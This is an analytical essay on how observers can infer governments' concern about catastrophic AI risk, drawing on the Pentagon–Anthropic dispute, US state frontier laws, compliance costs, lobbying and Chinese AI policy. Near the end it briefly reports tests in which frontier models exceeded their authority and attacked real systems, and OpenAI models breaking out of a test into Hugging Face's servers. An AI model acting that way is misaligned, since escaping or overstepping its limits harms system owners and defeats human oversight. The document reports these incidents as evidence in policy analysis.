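In 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, ordered the removal of an AI supplier's products after the supplier refused to drop its limits on military use. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events from the appeals court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national-security customers but still prohibited the use of its model, Claude, for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems presented a significant supply chain risk. Three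 days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

A federal appeals court upheld the exclusion 2–1 on 25 September. Anthropic then asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear it, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive.

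An analyst in Beijing might conclude that the American military wants autonomous weapons with no limits at all, but the Pentagon may have objected to a company having a veto rather than to the limits themselves. "Any lawful use" still leaves Congress free to make a use unlawful. If Congress proposed the same two prohibitions, the Pentagon's response would help show which interpretation is right, because it would have little reason to fight them if it minded only the veto.

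Under either interpretation, the Pentagon gave up a leading model to avoid two restrictions in a contract. This is good evidence of how much the department values its freedom of action, but much weaker evidence about whether officials think AI could escape human control. An official could be quite afraid of that and still want the military, rather than a company, to decide how to prevent it. One of the two restrictions was on surveillance, which has nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

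The dispute also matters for the state frontier laws, because they rely on companies to set their own limits. Suppose a developer's safety framework promised that its model would never fire a weapon without a person's approval, because the model might evade control. California could normally fine the company for breaking that promise. But if a Pentagon contract required the company to permit such use, California's conflict clause would probably release the company from its state duty to keep the promise. New York and Illinois have no such clause, but their developers face the same pressure. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argues that the ruling puts companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

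### What China says about military AI

No comparable quarrel between the PLA and a Chinese AI company has become public, so foreign observers depend heavily on official statements. Most of these favour caution. In a 2021 position paper for the United Nations, China called for weapon systems to stay under human control. In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In July 2026, according to AsiaOne, Xi said AI should "always remain under human control". That September a Chinese envoy to the United Nations, Sun Lei, urged governments to approach military AI cautiously, to avoid strategic miscalculation and an arms race.

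China gives up very little by making these statements, and even an insincere government would have a reason to make them. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* describes research suggesting that national-security experts would be less forgiving of a deadly mistake by a rival's AI-directed system than of one by a human, partly to punish the rival for delegating the decision to a machine. Every military therefore benefits if its rivals think it keeps people in charge. Sun's warning was also about what states might do to one another with AI, and a government could worry about that without thinking AI might escape human control.

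Chinese officials and officers should reveal more when they write for each other, but the writing that is public is mainly about performance. China's 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare" as being on the horizon and treated it as a competition the PLA had to keep up with. Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare for a 2024 study and found that defence experts saw several technological obstacles to China's use of military AI. Doubting that a system will work gives an officer a reason to delay it, but it is different from fearing that the system will be too capable.

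According to AsiaOne, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in a government outlet in September 2026 that advanced American models, such as Anthropic's Mythos, could seriously threaten China's critical information infrastructure. A government with that fear might restrain its own AI, but it might just as easily rush to build something equivalent.

### Scoring what nobody outside can see

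The exempt programmes are also secret, so a concerned government with strict secret rules for its army would look, from abroad, just like an unconcerned government with none. An observer can judge only the exemption itself, and nearly every government would write one. Suppose 95 percent of concerned governments and 99 percent of unconcerned ones would exempt their militaries. Seeing the exemption should then lower an observer's estimate that a government is concerned from 40 percent to 39. A law that bound the military would be far more informative, raising the same 40 percent estimate to 77.

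Differences in openness also distort comparisons between countries. Litigation made Anthropic's contract terms public, while a Chinese company that refused a demand from the PLA would probably do so in private, if it dared to refuse. An analyst who counts only visible refusals and reprisals will tend to conclude that the more open country is less careful.

An exemption weakens a law much more as evidence of restraint than as evidence of concern. In the earlier example of a race, B's narrow duty on loss of control raised the chance A gave to B holding back to about 22 percent, twice the 11 percent A needed to hold back itself. Suppose the duty exempts B's military, and A thinks that if B restrains its companies, there is only a 40 percent chance it will restrain its military too. The chance A gives to B restraining both is then just under 9 percent, so A races. A's estimate that B is concerned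 stays at the 72 percent to which the duty had raised it.

An analyst should therefore leave the score for belief almost unchanged, unless the drafting history shows that lawmakers could have covered dangerous military models and decided not to. For example, the California State Assembly lists the federal exclusion among the amendments to SB 53, but legislators had no power to regulate what they excluded, so the concession revealed very little about their fears. The score for restraint should depend on how much frontier work could move into the exempt part. Less could move where the army buys models that companies also sell to the public, and more where the state can train its own. Published military rules can restore some of the value that a law loses as evidence because of an exemption. If B's army adopted a testing rule for general-purpose models that outsiders could partly check, and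 A raised its 40 percent to 60 as a result, A's estimate of the chance that B would hold back would reach 13 percent, enough for A to hold back too.

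## Estimating what the rules cost: compliance figures and lobbying

A law that exempts the army can still restrain a country's companies, and it is better evidence of concern if that restraint is expensive. The separation condition depends on *C*, the rule's cost to the government that passes it, which nobody abroad can observe directly. Foreign analysts usually look instead at what companies spend on compliance and how hard they fight the rule, but much of what a company loses never becomes a loss to the government.

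| Cost | Who bears it first | When it hurts the government |
|---|---|---|
| Money for staff, tests and audits | Developers | Rarely, apart from its own spending on enforcement |
| Delay before release | Developers and their customers | When growth suffers |
| Lost capability, if a developer weakens or shelves a model | Developers and users | When the state wanted to use the model itself |
| Lost lead over foreign rivals | The whole country | At once, if its leaders care about the race |
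| Political price, such as lost donors and hostile campaigns | The politicians who back the rule | At once |

Money is the easiest of these costs to estimate, and the published figures are mostly about money.

### Published compliance estimates

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) put the cost of complying with the EU's planned requirements at 0.07 to 1.34 percent of the investment needed to build a general-purpose model. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, it assumed a team of five working for just over five months at San Francisco salaries (€644,000), outside evaluators (€410,000), and documentation and quality management (€360,000). The total is about €1.4 million, compared with an investment of almost €2 billion. The organisation drew on public data, expert interviews and costs in industries such as medical devices, and used the result to argue for stricter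 rules.

The best-known compliance estimate for New York's RAISE Act comes from a critic. In *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) asked several language models to read the bill and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year.

For SB 53, the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) reported only what the state would spend. The Department of Justice expected to need about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, mainly for eight staff.

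Assuming an hour of compliance work costs $300, Rinehart's highest figure comes to $843,000 for the first year. New York's full duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so this would be less than 0.17 percent of revenue for any of them.

An advocate of strict rules and a critic of them thus both arrived at small numbers, which makes it likely that paperwork is cheap for a frontier developer. Even so, estimates of this kind can mislead in several ways, and an observer can usually spot how:

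- *The estimate is for a different law.* A 2021 study put the cost of complying with the EU AI Act at up to 17 percent of the cost of an AI system. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) and *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) both repeat the figure, though it is older than the systemic-risk duties. Applied to the €2 billion model, it would give €339 million, about 240 times The Future Society's estimate. The date gives the problem away. The two newer estimates have a milder form of it, since The Future Society costed a draft by the European Parliament and Rinehart costed the RAISE Act before legislators narrowed it.
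- *The baseline is missing.* The Future Society counted only work beyond what developers already did, so their existing safety teams cost nothing in its figures. An opponent could count the same teams as a cost of the law. A total is hard to interpret unless it comes with a statement of what companies would have done anyway.
- *The comparison flatters the result.* The Future Society divided by the full purchase price of the chips, which can train other models later. If five models trained with 10^25 operations shared the hardware, the cost for each would rise from 0.42 to about 1.2 percent.
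- *There is little data behind the number.* Rinehart's highest figure for later years is almost six times the lowest. In an earlier piece for AEI, Rinehart had called compliance estimates "notoriously unreliable".
- *The estimate leaves out delay.* A company with $500 million in revenue could lose up to $42 million in sales if it had to wait a month, about fifty times the paperwork cost above. The American state laws don't make developers wait for approval, but the EU's Code of Practice could delay a model that its developer finds too risky.

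### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Companies know more about their own costs than outsiders do, so their lobbying is a second way to estimate what the rules cost. California offers the clearest comparison because the same senator, Scott Wiener, proposed a demanding bill in 2024 and a much milder one in 2025.

SB 1047, the 2024 bill, would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, fines could have reached 10 percent of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model that cost $1 billion in computing to train, the first fine could have been $100 million, a hundred times the maximum under SB 53.

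OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed SB 1047, while Elon Musk's xAI supported it, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten. Local News Matters reported that Google said the bill would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI, and that more than 130 startup founders joined the incubator Y Combinator in warning that its vague language could "kill California tech". A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), a group of trade associations and think tanks said the harms the bill addressed were theoretical but the damage to California's economy was "all too real".

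Some of this was exaggerated. SB 1047 was aimed at models that cost at least $100 million to train, as Rinehart notes, and few startups could afford that.

Anthropic cautiously supported the bill after helping to change it. According to THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the amended version's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that the company wasn't certain. About 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also backed the bill, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024), although all of those companies except Anthropic opposed it.

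Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) argues that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. This objection is to the bill's scope, so the veto is not good evidence that the bill would have cost too much.

Wiener's second bill, SB 53, required much less from the start, and legislators then cut it further to meet objections. According to the California State Assembly, they lowered the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, and made assessments of internally used models confidential. Anthropic, unions and AI safety groups endorsed the bill, and it passed the Assembly by 45 votes to 7.

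The Senate analysis of SB 53 lists eight opponents, all trade associations or business groups. No AI developer is listed as an opponent under its own name, though developers can object through their associations. The Chamber of Progress, a trade association, said the bill's protocols would create impractical burdens. It also objected to a threshold of $100 million in computing costs, which the final bill doesn't contain.

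These concessions are better evidence of cost than the warnings about ruin. Opponents got lawmakers to remove the audits and reduce the fines and the publicity, so those were probably the parts that developers expected to hurt them. The remaining rules were cheap partly because opponents had bargained away the expensive ones. The sponsors themselves called the requirements minimal compared with what companies were already doing voluntarily.

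New York's bill lost its ban on releasing risky models in a similar way. DLA Piper (2025) described the planned amendment in December 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

### Campaign money in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz backed a $100 million network of super PACs called Leading the Future, Fortune (2025) reported. Super PACs are American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections. The network wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. In *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), Campaign Legal Center counted more than $180 million in gifts from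 AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and similar groups before the 2026 midterm elections. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 races for Congress, Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member and an author of the RAISE Act, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

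The $8.1 million is almost ten times Rinehart's highest estimate of what the RAISE Act would cost a company in its first year. Leading the Future may have expected costs much larger than paperwork, for instance if other states copied the law or New York tightened it. Or it may have wanted to frighten other legislators. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC as a model for such groups. That PAC built up a large fund, then used it to punish candidates who favoured regulation and reward those who didn't.

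The $180 million was also small relative to the industry, about 0.4 percent of the $41 billion that the American AI market earned in 2025, by Campaign Legal Center's figures. If all of it had gone to fighting regulation, it would have paid for itself by reducing the chance of rules costing $3.6 billion by five percentage points. Much of it also had little to do with any particular law. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of the groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Observers therefore can't use campaign money to measure what one state's law costs.

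For politicians, however, the money can hurt directly. A legislator who writes a law that barely affects companies may still face an $8 million campaign. This political risk varies a great deal. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill, but Fiefia campaigned against AI money and won a race for the state senate. Where voters dislike AI companies, what looks like a political risk may be a side benefit, because regulating the companies can win votes.

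### What opposition and endorsement can mean

Heavy opposition to a rule may mean that it would constrain companies, or only that they exaggerate its cost. Suppose trade associations fight 90 percent of expensive bills and 70 percent of cheap ones. Their opposition is then weak evidence that a bill is expensive, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. An observer learns more when a company changes its position after a specific amendment, as Anthropic did on SB 1047. The employees' letter is also more informative than a trade association's, because its signers worked on the models and had little reason to play down a ruinous cost when their pay depended on these companies.

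Endorsement is just as ambiguous. Senator Scott Wiener's office said that SB 53 turned voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law, to "establish a level playing field". A company that already keeps such commitments pays almost nothing extra and gains if careless rivals have to catch up. During the debate over SB 1047, some critics worried that regulation would serve a few large developers at the expense of competition, according to Fortune (2024). SB 53 exempts smaller developers from most of its duties, which would be unlikely in a law written to protect the largest ones.

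A company's support for a rule doesn't prove that the rule is weak, because a company could profit from a rule that makes it do more for safety. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer of general-purpose AI and a specialist who adapts it, for example for hospitals. The two share the revenue, and each is tempted to leave the spending on safety to the other. Suitable minimum standards for both can raise safety and both companies' profits, because each can then rely on the other to contribute.

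In their model, a cheap rule can also do harm. If only the specialist must meet a standard, and that standard is no higher than the two would have reached anyway, the developer can do less and leave the specialist to make up the difference, and total safety may fall. This doesn't happen when the rule binds only the developer, as the state frontier laws do.

*How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reported that Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI said they would follow the EU's Code of Practice, and that Meta refused. Companies that don't sign may find it more expensive to show that they obey the law. Signing therefore suggests that following the Code is cheaper than showing compliance another way, but not that the systemic-risk duties are cheap.

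### The cost of China's filing system

China's rules for generative AI looked expensive when they were new. Qi's *AI in Chains* argued in late 2023 that they could stall the industry. Content controls would narrow the data available for training, and providers would have to file their algorithms, complete a security assessment, and train and certify the people who label data. Large companies could probably manage this, but Qi expected it to drain the resources of smaller ones, which by one estimate made up 44 percent of the companies that had filed algorithms.

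Part of this happened. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, reports that some companies waited several months for approval and that others gave up generative AI for industrial uses. But Chinese companies later largely caught up with American ones, and DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, shook confidence in Silicon Valley. Sheehan attributes this mainly to researchers, capital and engineering rather than regulation, but says it also helped that officials wrote narrow rules, revised them quickly and became more reasonable as they learned about the technology.

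China's success doesn't show that the rules did its AI companies no harm. They might have caught up sooner without the rules, and the success stories leave out the companies that left the field. The rules delayed public releases more than research. A laboratory could keep training its next model while it waited for permission to release the last one, so the country lost months of sales and user feedback but didn't necessarily fall months behind in research.

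The strength of a signal depends on the cost a government *expected* when it acted. If Beijing shared Qi's fears in 2023, it accepted a serious risk to an industry that was already behind, even though the damage turned out to be small. That would be strong evidence that it cared about the purpose of the rules, which was mostly to control content. Governments can also greatly overestimate the cost. In May 2026 Trump called off an order that would have created a *voluntary* programme for testing models 90 days before release, saying that he didn't want to hinder America's lead over China. He signed a 30-day version two weeks later. A president who thinks that even voluntary tests could lose America its lead would see mandatory tests as a great sacrifice.

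### Whether a rule that slows nobody can signal anything

A rule that slows nobody can still separate concerned governments from unconcerned ones if an unconcerned government would gain less from the rule than its small cost. In the notation used earlier, suppose that foreign approval is worth nothing to a state's legislators (*B* = 0), the side benefit *m* is 0.5 and the cost *C* is 1, mostly from annoying donors. An unconcerned legislature would lose 0.5 by passing the rule, so it wouldn't pass it, while a concerned one would if it valued the added safety, *s*, at 0.5 or more.

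But the observer learns nothing more about *s*, which could be 0.5 or 50, because a mildly worried legislature and one that expects disaster would both pass a rule that costs so little. If the same rule cost 12, only a legislature that valued the added safety at 11.5 or more would pass it. California's law therefore can't show that its legislators would accept a slower AI industry to reduce the risk. SB 1047 came closer to testing that, since both houses passed it despite warnings that it would hurt the state's economy. An observer who treats that vote as evidence of the legislature's concern should also count the veto when judging the state as a whole.

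## Separating fear of catastrophe from other motives: the case of China

A burdensome rule, such as China's 2023 measures on generative AI, shows that a government badly wants something. To work out what, an observer has to compare the rule with all the purposes it could serve.

### The motive test

The comparison has three steps:

1. List the purposes that could have led this government to regulate AI.
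2. For each one, write down what the rule would contain if the government had no other purpose.
3. Check the actual rule for provisions that only one purpose explains, and for provisions that a purpose calls for but the rule lacks.

If a country makes AI companies register the addresses of their data centres, that is only weak evidence that it fears a catastrophe. A government that feared runaway AI might want the addresses so that it knew where to cut the power, but it might also want them to tax the data centres, guard them against sabotage or plan its electricity grid. If the same country makes companies rehearse shutting down a model that resists, that is stronger evidence, because the requirement is hard to explain except by fear of losing control.

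Each extra purpose a provision serves adds to its side benefit, *m* in the separation condition. It helps to do the second step before studying the provision closely, because people who have already read it can usually make it fit the motive they suspected.

### China's other reasons to regulate

Beijing has at least five reasons to regulate AI that have nothing to do with catastrophe.

| Purpose | What a rule with only this purpose would contain | What China has |
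|---|---|---|
| Information control | Tests for political content, for services with a large audience | The 2023 measures and their technical standard |
| Social stability | Limits on fakes, fraud and emotional dependence | Rules on deepfakes, labels and companion chatbots |
| Industrial policy | Adoption targets and freedom for research | The "AI plus" campaign; the 2023 measures exempt research |
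| Technological sovereignty | Support for domestic chips and software | Official calls for both |
| Diplomatic standing | Principles in English and bodies that meet foreigners | The governance frameworks and a safety association |
| Fear of catastrophe | Tests for help with weapons, deception and self-copying, including in unreleased models | Warnings and advice, none of it binding |

A desire for technological sovereignty is easy to mistake for fear of catastrophe, because Chinese officials use the same words for both. For years senior leaders have called for AI that is "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". Sheehan judged from the context that they meant national security and Chinese control of AI, rather than the technical safety of the systems. DigiChina's *Forum* likewise lists a preference for domestic technology among the things "security" can mean in Chinese discussions. A "controllable"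 model may be one that no foreign supplier can switch off. In September 2026 Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research group Omdia, described AI as a "core sovereignty capability" for Beijing, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026).

Confidence in its own powers could also explain why China has no binding duty on loss of control. The Straits Times suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, blacking out the internet and detaining those responsible. A government that confident could accept that advanced AI is dangerous and still see little value in a special testing duty, so its *s* in the separation condition would be small. Its confidence may be misplaced, since a blackout in China would not stop a model running on computers abroad.

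### When Beijing tightened its rules and when it relaxed them

A government driven mainly by fear of catastrophe would tighten its rules as models became more capable. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, found that Beijing instead alternates between tightening control when it feels technologically strong and putting growth first when it feels weak.

From 2017 to early 2020, China invested heavily in AI and regulated it very little. Then Chinese companies came to dominate the world market for facial recognition, the economy grew by 8.4 percent in 2021, and the leadership cracked down on technology firms. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) wrote its rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes in this period. The agency worried, for example, that personalised feeds would replace the top stories that officials had approved.

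When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, China's economy was struggling, and the release showed how far Chinese developers had fallen behind. The CAC's first draft of the generative AI rules, in April 2023, still followed the old approach. It required "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" in all training data and outputs, which no developer could guarantee. Chinese scholars published objections, the technology company Baidu lobbied quietly, and the CAC softened the final version in July. So the arrival of much more capable AI led Beijing to relax its rules.

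This is evidence that fear of catastrophe was not behind the 2023 rules, but weaker evidence about what officials believed. Much of the argument over the draft was about content and data, so softening it did little to raise the risk of catastrophe. A government that feared catastrophe might also have avoided slowing its own firms while a rival was ahead, as in the earlier example of a race. According to Sheehan, Chinese discussion of extreme risks only picked up in 2023, so the earlier part of the cycle is little evidence about concern over them.

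Singer and Sheehan date a new phase from early 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. Beijing regained confidence in its technology, but the economy stayed weak, so the two conditions no longer moved together. They expect this to make Chinese policy harder to predict. If Beijing tightened its rules on frontier models while growth was weak, the old cycle would not fully explain it, and fear of catastrophe would become a more likely reason.

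### How Western analysts disagree

Analysts who think Chinese concern is real tend to cite the country's scientists first. In 2021 Wen Gao, the director of a major AI laboratory, co-wrote a paper about machines that improve themselves until they far surpass human abilities. He and his colleagues warned that without countermeasures the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". Sheehan points out that Gao is the only scientist to have led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the party's top leadership. In October 2023 Andrew Yao, probably China's most respected computer scientist, joined foreign colleagues in warning that unchecked AI could lead to human extinction. They asked large companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Their co-author Xue Lan chaired the science ministry's advisory committee on AI governance.

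None of the five other purposes explains Gao's paper well. But the paper is evidence of Gao's own beliefs, and Sheehan was less sure that such concerns had reached the officials who make decisions. China signed the Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI risks at a British summit in 2023. Signing imposed no new obligations and ensured that China would be included in future talks, so even a government with no fear of catastrophe would have had good reason to sign.

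*AI Policy in China* (Ng, 2024) explains that Concordia AI is a social enterprise in Beijing that works on AI safety and governance. Ng, who works there, said in Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* that discussion of frontier safety had taken off after ChatGPT. Concordia's staff know the Chinese debate at first hand, as few foreign analysts do. But Concordia promotes AI safety in China and benefits if people believe the effort is working, so observers should discount its optimism a little.

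The opposite view is that Chinese AI safety is censorship under another name. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) comes close to this when it warns that China's idea of safe AI differs fundamentally from the one emerging elsewhere. China's binding generative AI rules support this view, but the clause in the party's 2024 blueprint doesn't, because it is about public safety. An expert whom China Media Project interviewed around that time made the same point and offered a third interpretation, that officials had stopped treating AI mainly as a problem of public opinion and now saw it as a matter of national power and geopolitical position. That would explain why top leaders were paying closer attention to AI, without either censorship or fear of catastrophe as the motive.

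Lee, writing for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, describes the American debate as one between safety and speed, and the Chinese debate as one between control and speed. The state security ministry and the CAC favour control, while the planning commission and the industry ministry favour speed. The "AI plus" campaign aims for adoption of AI agents and smart devices above 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The camps overlap, since the industry ministry helped issue the labelling rules. A third, much weaker group worries about frontier risks, including some people in the science ministry and at the Shanghai AI Laboratory. For a Chinese company, a politically sensitive answer from its chatbot is a more immediate threat than a dangerous capability.

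Lee's account can explain why sincere warnings and censorship rules coexist, because different people wrote them. It also suggests a way to test whether the concern is spreading beyond that weak third group. If it is, officials from the stronger camps should begin to ask for things that neither control nor speed requires.

There are some signs of this. In October 2026 Hu Naying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, described a shift from AI that produces harmful text to AI that takes unauthorised actions. In Xinhua's *AI越界警示* (2026), Hu reported that some frontier models tested by the institute had exceeded their authority and attacked real systems under certain conditions. Hu called for independent testing of highly autonomous models before release, and again after major updates or when an agent receives new tools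 or permissions.

The proposed tests cover what an agent does rather than what it writes, so censorship doesn't explain them. Industrial policy partly does, because businesses are more likely to buy agents that stay within their permissions. Hu also gives a diplomatic reason: good test results would increase China's influence over international rules. But independent testing before release would slow the launch of new models, and it would be strange for an institute that favors rapid AI development to want that unless its staff were worried. Still, this is one researcher's proposal, and Hu adds that recent incidents don't prove AI is generally out of control.

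In November the website of the party's theory journal, *Qiushi* (2026), went further, warning that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and might even threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. It also notes that some may take the warning as the journal's own view, and that the warning doesn't call for slowing down. The warning follows passages on deepfakes and attacks on water and power systems, and the next paragraph is a complaint that a few rich countries own 87 percent of large AI models.

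That complaint serves Beijing's diplomacy among developing countries, as did an earlier article on the same website. The article appeared in July, after OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into the servers of the AI platform Hugging Face. It treated loss of control as a real risk, but blamed lax American policy and criticized the EU for being too strict. A government with no fear of AI could have used the accident to make its own approach look balanced, but it would have had less reason to tell party members, in Chinese, that humanity might not survive.

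### China's AI safety association

China launched CnAISDA, its AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025, alongside an international AI summit in Paris. Other governments had already formed a network of national AI safety institutes without China, and DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) interprets CnAISDA as a way to join international discussions on AI safety. A government that feared catastrophe would want such a body to have staff, laboratories and access to unreleased models, while one that wanted only to join the discussions would appoint some famous members and give them no power over Chinese companies.

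In 2025 CnAISDA looked more like the first. Elmgren, Singer and Guest wrote in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that CnAISDA had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese. Its main spokesperson was Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. Many observers had expected the oversight system in the party's blueprint to become an institute that tested frontier models at home, but CnAISDA was mostly a platform for talking to foreigners. Its founding document calls for early warning thresholds for AI that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans", but until someone sets those thresholds, a government that wasn't worried about such risks could just as easily say the same.

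CnAISDA's structure is a poor reason to dismiss it. It is a coalition of existing institutions, but so are its Canadian and French counterparts, and the arrangement let Beijing avoid choosing among rivals. Some members do serious work. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia published a framework for managing frontier risks, along with test results for Chinese and foreign models. Chinese researchers had previously done little work on risks such as strategic deception or the spread of biological and nuclear weapons. The release came during Shanghai's big annual AI conference, where foreigners would notice, but China could have made a good impression there without learning to run the tests.

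Elmgren and colleagues conclude that CnAISDA had taken little substantive action, and that giving it a larger role at home would be stronger evidence of concern among China's leaders. But their longer paper, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), calls the association's creation a pivotal moment. If 60 percent of concerned governments and 50 percent of unconcerned ones would set up such a body, its existence should raise an observer's estimate of the probability that China's government is concerned only from 40 percent to 44 percent.

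### Sorting Chen Yixin's six risks

On 13 September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on AI in a magazine of the CAC. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reported it abroad as a warning about threats to China's political, economic and social stability. The essay is useful for the motive test because Chen lists six risks and explains each one, whereas someone who saw only the headline might have concluded that he fears AI catastrophe. The table follows the version on the finance site JRJ.

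| Risk | Chen's explanation | Motive that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Political security | Hostile forces use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up conflict | Information control |
| Cyberattacks | American models such as Claude Mythos make it faster to find and exploit software flaws | National defence |
| Espionage and leaks | Foreign spies mine data, and Chinese users put secrets into foreign AI products | Counter-intelligence and technological sovereignty |
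| Unequal development | Some countries block others' access to technology in the name of national security | Technological sovereignty and industrial policy |
| Social governance | Opaque algorithms amplify bias, nobody knows who is liable, and laws lag behind | Social stability |
| Military affairs | The side with the better algorithms gains the initiative in war | Military competition |

None of the six risks involves an AI system escaping its operators' control, and neither Lee's account nor China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) mentions that possibility. The second risk comes closest to catastrophe, because an automated attack on power or water systems could kill many people. But a minister who expected foreign hackers to use every new tool would have written the same thing. The fourth risk is a complaint about having too little advanced AI, and export controls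 are one of its main examples.

Chen's opening supports the same interpretation. Chen calls AI a strategic industry and a "new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers", and says innovation should be the primary driving force and security the baseline requirement (*2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, translated by Cowhig, 2026).

Some of the remedies could still reduce the risk of catastrophe. Chen wants a platform that monitors AI risks and gives early warning, stronger security reviews, and faster work on laws that cover research and development as well as use. Covering research would be new, because the 2023 measures exempt laboratories that don't serve the public. But a law on research could equally provide subsidies, and the proposals also include more work on domestic chips and software. An observer would have to check whether the law required tests of unreleased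 models.

Chen's omission of loss of control is weak evidence about whether the Chinese government as a whole is concerned about it. A minister of state security is responsible for countering espionage and subversion, and would write about those threats whatever the rest of the government believed about runaway AI. Suppose 60 percent of concerned governments and 90 percent of unconcerned ones would have a security minister who left out loss of control. An observer who thought there was a 40 percent chance that the government was concerned should then lower that estimate to 31 percent after reading the essay. The essay is much better evidence about which purposes a powerful ministry wants AI rules to serve, since Chen was writing for a magazine of the regulator that drafts many of those rules.

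### The same test in the West

A Chinese analyst could ask the same questions about Western rules, where the most common rival explanations are trade protection, child safety and advantage for large companies.

The EU has few frontier developers, so any rule on frontier models will mostly burden foreign firms. Trade protection is therefore a plausible reason for the EU to have such a rule, but it doesn't explain the rule's content. A protectionist could use any expensive duty, preferably one that European firms could avoid, and would not need to ask whether a model might escape human control. The systemic-risk duties also depend on computing power, not nationality.

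Lawmakers concerned mainly with children would require age checks and limit companion chatbots. The definition of catastrophic risk in the American state frontier laws has almost nothing to do with how children use AI. Child safety might still have helped these laws pass, if legislators wanted to look tough on technology companies in general. An observer can test this by checking whether the sponsors talked about children or about weapons and loss of control.

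LaBossiere (2026), in *Will AI Kill Us All?*, argues for the third explanation, that AI companies can use talk of doomsday to persuade governments to adopt rules that well-funded firms can meet but new competitors can't. This would fit a licensing system with high fixed costs. It fits California's law poorly because that law exempts smaller developers, but it is a good reason to be suspicious if large companies later ask to remove the exemption.

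### Why mixed motives still leave some evidence

Contrary to what sceptics sometimes argue, a rule that serves censorship or industrial policy can also be evidence of concern about catastrophe, if that concern affected whether the government passed it.

Suppose a government unconcerned about catastrophe would adopt a provision for other reasons with probability *q*. A concerned government has the same reasons, and when they aren't enough, its fear leads it to adopt the provision 30 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio is then (*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*)) ÷ *q*. The values of *q* in the table are illustrative.

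| Provision | *q* | Probability if concerned | Likelihood ratio | 40 percent becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
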